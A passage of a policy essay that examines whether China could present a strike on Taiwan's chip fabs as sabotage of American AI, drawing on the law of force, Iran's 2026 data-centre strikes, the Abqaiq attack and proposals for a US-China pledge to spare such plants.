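America's defence treaties in Asia cover armed attacks on territory, forces, ships or aircraft, and a Taiwanese factory with American customers is none of these. A president who wanted to call the strike an attack on the United States could not rely on those treaties either, and would have to make the case himself.

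### The law on force and on civilian objects

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Beijing would argue that the article doesn't cover Taiwan because Taiwan isn't a state. That argument has some weight, since most governments do not recognise Taiwan. But many international lawyers think the ban also protects a government with long and settled control of a territory, even if others dispute its statehood, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the ban by denying that its target was a state.

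The argument from self-defence is weaker. Article 51 of the Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and building a powerful computer program is not an armed attack. Some governments accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but they usually demand something close to the standard that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out after the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States to destroy a rebel supply ship. Webster required the need to be instant and overwhelming, with no time to deliberate. A strike on fabs could hardly meet that standard, because the strike works only if it comes many months before the danger it is meant to prevent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and pleaded self-defence against a future bomb, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the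 attack.

Even in a lawful war, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that China has joined defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The protocol covers wars between states, so Beijing might say it does not apply inside China, but the customary rules for civil wars also protect civilian objects.

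A fab might qualify as a military objective, since some of TSMC's chips end up in weapons. American military lawyers also use a broader test than most others, which counts plants that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, and American aircraft bombed the Islamic State's oil business on that basis. Beijing could cite that test, but it would still have to show that processors bound for a commercial data centre gave the United States a military advantage in a war already under way, and there might be no war at the time of the strike.

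An attacker also has to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, applies this test to data centres that serve both soldiers and civilians. An attacker can rarely tell how much of a commercial data centre an enemy's forces are using, and must count lost data and failed public services as part of the harm. Military use is even harder to estimate for a fab, because no one in Beijing could know whether a processor leaving TSMC would be used to draft emails or guide a drone.

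### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, a government made a claim much like the one imagined for Beijing. The United States and Israel had launched a surprise assault on Iran on 28 February. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack put two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's UAE region out of action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking and payments failed for some customers.

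RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE sites deliberately, but highly unlikely that it knew whether American or Israeli forces were using them. Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the branch of its armed forces that carried out the campaign, said it wanted to find out what part the sites played in supporting the enemy.

Tehran described its whole campaign in the Gulf as aimed at the United States. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was hitting only "US bases, interests and military installations" that happened to be on its neighbours' soil. The New Arab's *Iran's Araghchi denies attacks on Gulf civilian sites, offers investigation* (2026) reports him as saying that Iran could not reach American territory and so had to respond in the region. He applied the same reasoning to American businesses. After an attack on an Iranian bank, Iran said it had targeted Citibank branches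 in Bahrain and the UAE. Araghchi called the neighbours friends and offered them a joint investigation of the damage. He also suggested that some of the drones might have been American copies, which is hard to reconcile with his defence of the strikes.

In April the Revolutionary Guard openly claimed to have struck "the data centres of two American companies", Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Two days earlier, Iranian state media had named a dozen American technology firms as targets, including Nvidia, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

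The hosts rejected all of this. On the first day of the Iranian missile attacks, before any drone reached Amazon's facilities, the Emirati government called the attacks a flagrant violation of national sovereignty. When United Nations investigators described Iran's strikes as "retaliatory", the UAE's envoy in Geneva objected to the word and argued that accepting any such justification would set a dangerous precedent (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE Rejects Characterization of Iran's Attacks as "Retaliatory"*, 2026). He said seven people had been killed and 145 injured in his country, and claimed the right of self-defence. In Khaleej Times' *'Not party to this war'*, another Emirati diplomat rejected the use of the country's territory for "settling scores", an objection Taipei could make in the same words.

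On 11 March the Security Council sided with the hosts in Resolution 2817, which Jewish Virtual Library reproduces in *UN Security Council Resolution Condemning Iranian Attacks on Gulf States* (2026). The council condemned Iran's attacks "against the territories of" seven states as a breach of international law, affirmed the right of self-defence against them, and deplored the targeting of civilian objects. It did not mention data centres or the American and Israeli war on Iran. Thirteen members, including the United States, voted in favour, and 135 countries co-sponsored the text.

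The US government therefore endorsed the host governments' description. It was already at war with Iran, so it did not need to decide whether a drone strike on an Amazon building was an attack on America. In a Taiwan crisis, it would have to make that decision while still at peace with China, which has nuclear weapons.

China and Russia abstained. AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks Gulf states* (2026) attributes this to anger that the resolution ignored the American and Israeli attacks. Beijing could have vetoed the text. By abstaining, it let the council rule that a country attacked on its own soil is a victim, even if the attacker says its quarrel is with the United States.

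Tehran's distinction did not last through the war. Iran offered to stop attacking the Gulf states if they closed the American bases on their territory. The UAE said instead that the war had strengthened its ties with Washington, according to The New Arab's *UAE doubles down on support for Washington* (2026). By May, Araghchi was accusing the UAE of taking part in the war and saying it could not "play the victim", The New Region reports. In July the Revolutionary Guard claimed another strike on Amazon in Bahrain, though W.Media, in *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), found no confirmation from the company. In mid-November the UAE condemned a renewed Iranian attack on Bahrain.

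Iran had a better case for its label than Beijing would have. Amazon, an American company, owned the data centres, American forces had bases in both host countries, and the United States had attacked Iran first. TSMC is Taiwanese, and in Beijing's scenario nobody has attacked China. The host countries still saw an attack on themselves, and Taipei would have even more reason to do so.

Beijing's place in the United Nations would give it one advantage over Tehran. Taiwan is not a member, so it could not bring a complaint as the Gulf states did, though a friendly government might. China could also veto any resolution that imposed measures on it. It would probably escape formal condemnation by the Security Council because of its veto, but a vote in the General Assembly could still show how many countries believed China's explanation.

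### The attack on Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the oilfield at Khurais. Saudi output fell by about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly half the country's production and 5% of the world's. Customers across the world depended on the single site at Abqaiq, as they do on a leading fab.

The Houthi movement in Yemen said it had attacked the Saudi oil facilities in response to the Saudi war there. Iran denied involvement. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, blamed Iran the same day for what he called an unprecedented attack on the world's energy supply, and later called it an act of war. The Saudi government showed journalists the wreckage and said Iran had unquestionably sponsored the attack. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said it had struck the heart of the global energy industry, not just the Saudi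 one.

Saudi and American officials described the attack on the Saudi oil plant by its effect on the plant's customers, as Beijing would want people to describe an attack on TSMC. But the officials were counting those customers as victims alongside Saudi Arabia. Nobody concluded that, because the oil was for export, Saudi Arabia had not been attacked.

The response was still mild. Donald Trump said it "was an attack on Saudi Arabia, and that wasn't an attack on us". He tightened sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia. American officials later told reporters of a secret cyberattack on Iran. Neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia bombed Iran, and the Saudi crown prince said he preferred a political solution.

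That restraint is the most encouraging part of the precedent for Beijing, but little of it would apply to a strike on the fabs. No one died at Abqaiq, the Saudis restored most of the lost output within weeks, and Iran never admitted responsibility, which let everyone avoid a direct answer. A missile strike on the fabs would probably kill workers and would stop production for years. Beijing's argument also depends on admitting what it did and why.

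### Could the label still be useful?

Trump's remark points to a difficulty in Beijing's argument. An American president who did not want to fight over Taiwan would prefer to say that China had attacked Taiwan, which the United States has no treaty to defend. Beijing's spokesman would be telling him and the American public that the United States was the target. Beijing would intend this to keep the crisis small, but it would make it harder for a reluctant president to stay out. It would also help a president who wanted to fight explain why the attack concerned Americans.

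A US president might still find the label "sabotage" useful. If Beijing said that it had finished and wanted nothing else, he could respond with sanctions, money for fabs in Arizona and an embargo on chipmaking equipment, and present these as a fitting answer to an attack on an industry. But he would be responding more to the promise not to invade than to the label, and he could accept that promise without agreeing that the attack was only sabotage.

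America's allies would have their own reasons to prefer a less serious label than "attack". Japan's law allows its forces to fight beside the United States if an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival. A Japanese government that wanted to stay out could say that damage to factories did not meet this test, and one that wanted to join could point to Japan's own need for the chips and to missiles flying near its southern islands. Ministers would use the label to justify a decision they had already made for other reasons.

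Outside the American alliances, dozens of governments accept that Taiwan is part of China. Many would call the strike an internal affair and carry on trading. The sovereignty argument would be enough for them, and they might like China's AI justification much less. Countries building AI with American chips, such as the UAE, would take that justification as a claim that China had a right to bomb the suppliers of any AI it feared.

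Calling the attack sabotage of American AI might help Beijing most at home. If Washington and its allies responded with less than war, Chinese leaders could tell their public that the operation had achieved its limited aim. That would make it easier to stop, which matters in a crisis between nuclear powers. But this benefit would come only after the attack, and the label would not persuade people in Taiwan under missile fire that the target was American AI rather than Taiwan.

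### Stokes's proposals and the Chinese reaction

Americans have discussed a similar strike on China. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wants Washington to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. The proposal comes from CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. The South China Morning Post covered it in September, and other outlets reported it in stronger terms, including TechRadar in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

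None of the report's nine closing recommendations is to bomb data centres. The closest is to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, at what point and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first, and wants AGI on the agenda of diplomatic talks with Beijing.

The headlines did have some basis. TechRadar quotes passages in which Stokes lists what a trailing country might do. It could use infiltrators or hackers to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems", which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He lists missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option. The South China Morning Post adds that he wants Washington to consider preventive strikes, before China finishes its system. It also reports that at an online event in early September he urged American agencies to work out what intelligence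 would justify such strikes.

A Chinese spokesman could quote all of this to argue that a former White House official had proposed bombing a rival's AI infrastructure, and that China had done the same with more restraint by not attacking American soil. The phrase "the leading state" would also help his case, because the United States currently leads.

The parallel is limited because Stokes holds no office and his proposals are not American policy. His targets are also in the rival's own territory, so the Chinese equivalent would be a strike on Virginia. Nothing in his list justifies attacking a third party's factories. He also argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", which undermines the claim of desperate necessity that Beijing would have to make.

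China's reaction would embarrass the spokesman more. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party-controlled Global Times, treats data centres as civilian infrastructure and calls talk of attacking them "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warns that the global digital order would collapse once anyone could label another country's "chip plants" a strategic threat. Beijing's claim would require it to apply that label itself, to chip plants that it says belong to China. The editorial does not bind the government, which could survive the inconsistency, but Washington and Taipei would quote it on the first day.

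On balance, the proposals make it slightly easier for Beijing to state its claim, but they don't make the claim more believable. They help Beijing most with audiences that already think the United States breaks the rules it sets for others. American talk of destroying TSMC if China invades helps with the same audiences and, unlike the proposals, concerns the factories at issue.

### Could the two governments agree to spare the plants?

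Rivals have sometimes agreed in advance not to attack certain targets. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988 to protect each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even in years of crisis. Supporters of MAIM already want governments to tell each other which steps would provoke which response, so a list of forbidden targets would be a natural addition.

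Such an agreement would benefit both sides. American developers would keep their supply, and a mutual pledge would also cover the Chinese fabs and data centres that Stokes and others have discussed attacking or sabotaging. The agreement would also lower the risk of a Chinese exercise near Taiwan's fabs setting off a panic.

Taiwan's status makes the list very hard to write. India and Pakistan each listed sites on territory they controlled. Beijing would not sign a promise to Washington to spare factories in what it considers a Chinese province, because signing would concede that the United States had a say there. Washington could not easily bargain over Taiwan's factories without Taipei, and Beijing would refuse to let Taipei take part in the talks. The two governments might avoid these problems with a general pledge to leave alone all plants that make or house civilian computing hardware,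 without mentioning Taiwan, so that China could keep the pledge without acknowledging that it had promised Washington anything about the island.

A general pledge would still be difficult to police. A missile strike would be obvious, but neither government could prove that a failed pump or a corrupted file was an accident. Both countries have endorsed a 2015 United Nations norm against peacetime cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, yet each accuses the other of preparing such attacks. The pledge would be most useful against open attacks, because it would make them harder to excuse afterwards as sabotage.

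The two governments now have a place to raise the idea. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. On 25 September, after the two leaders had met again, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

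The dialogue's known results so far are an incident channel and a commitment to keep talking. There is no known agreement on attacks against AI hardware, and neither government has said publicly that it has raised Taiwan's plants in the talks. The channel could still be valuable if a fab stopped without explanation, because Chinese officials could use it to deny responsibility before anyone in Washington or Taipei had to decide how to class the event.
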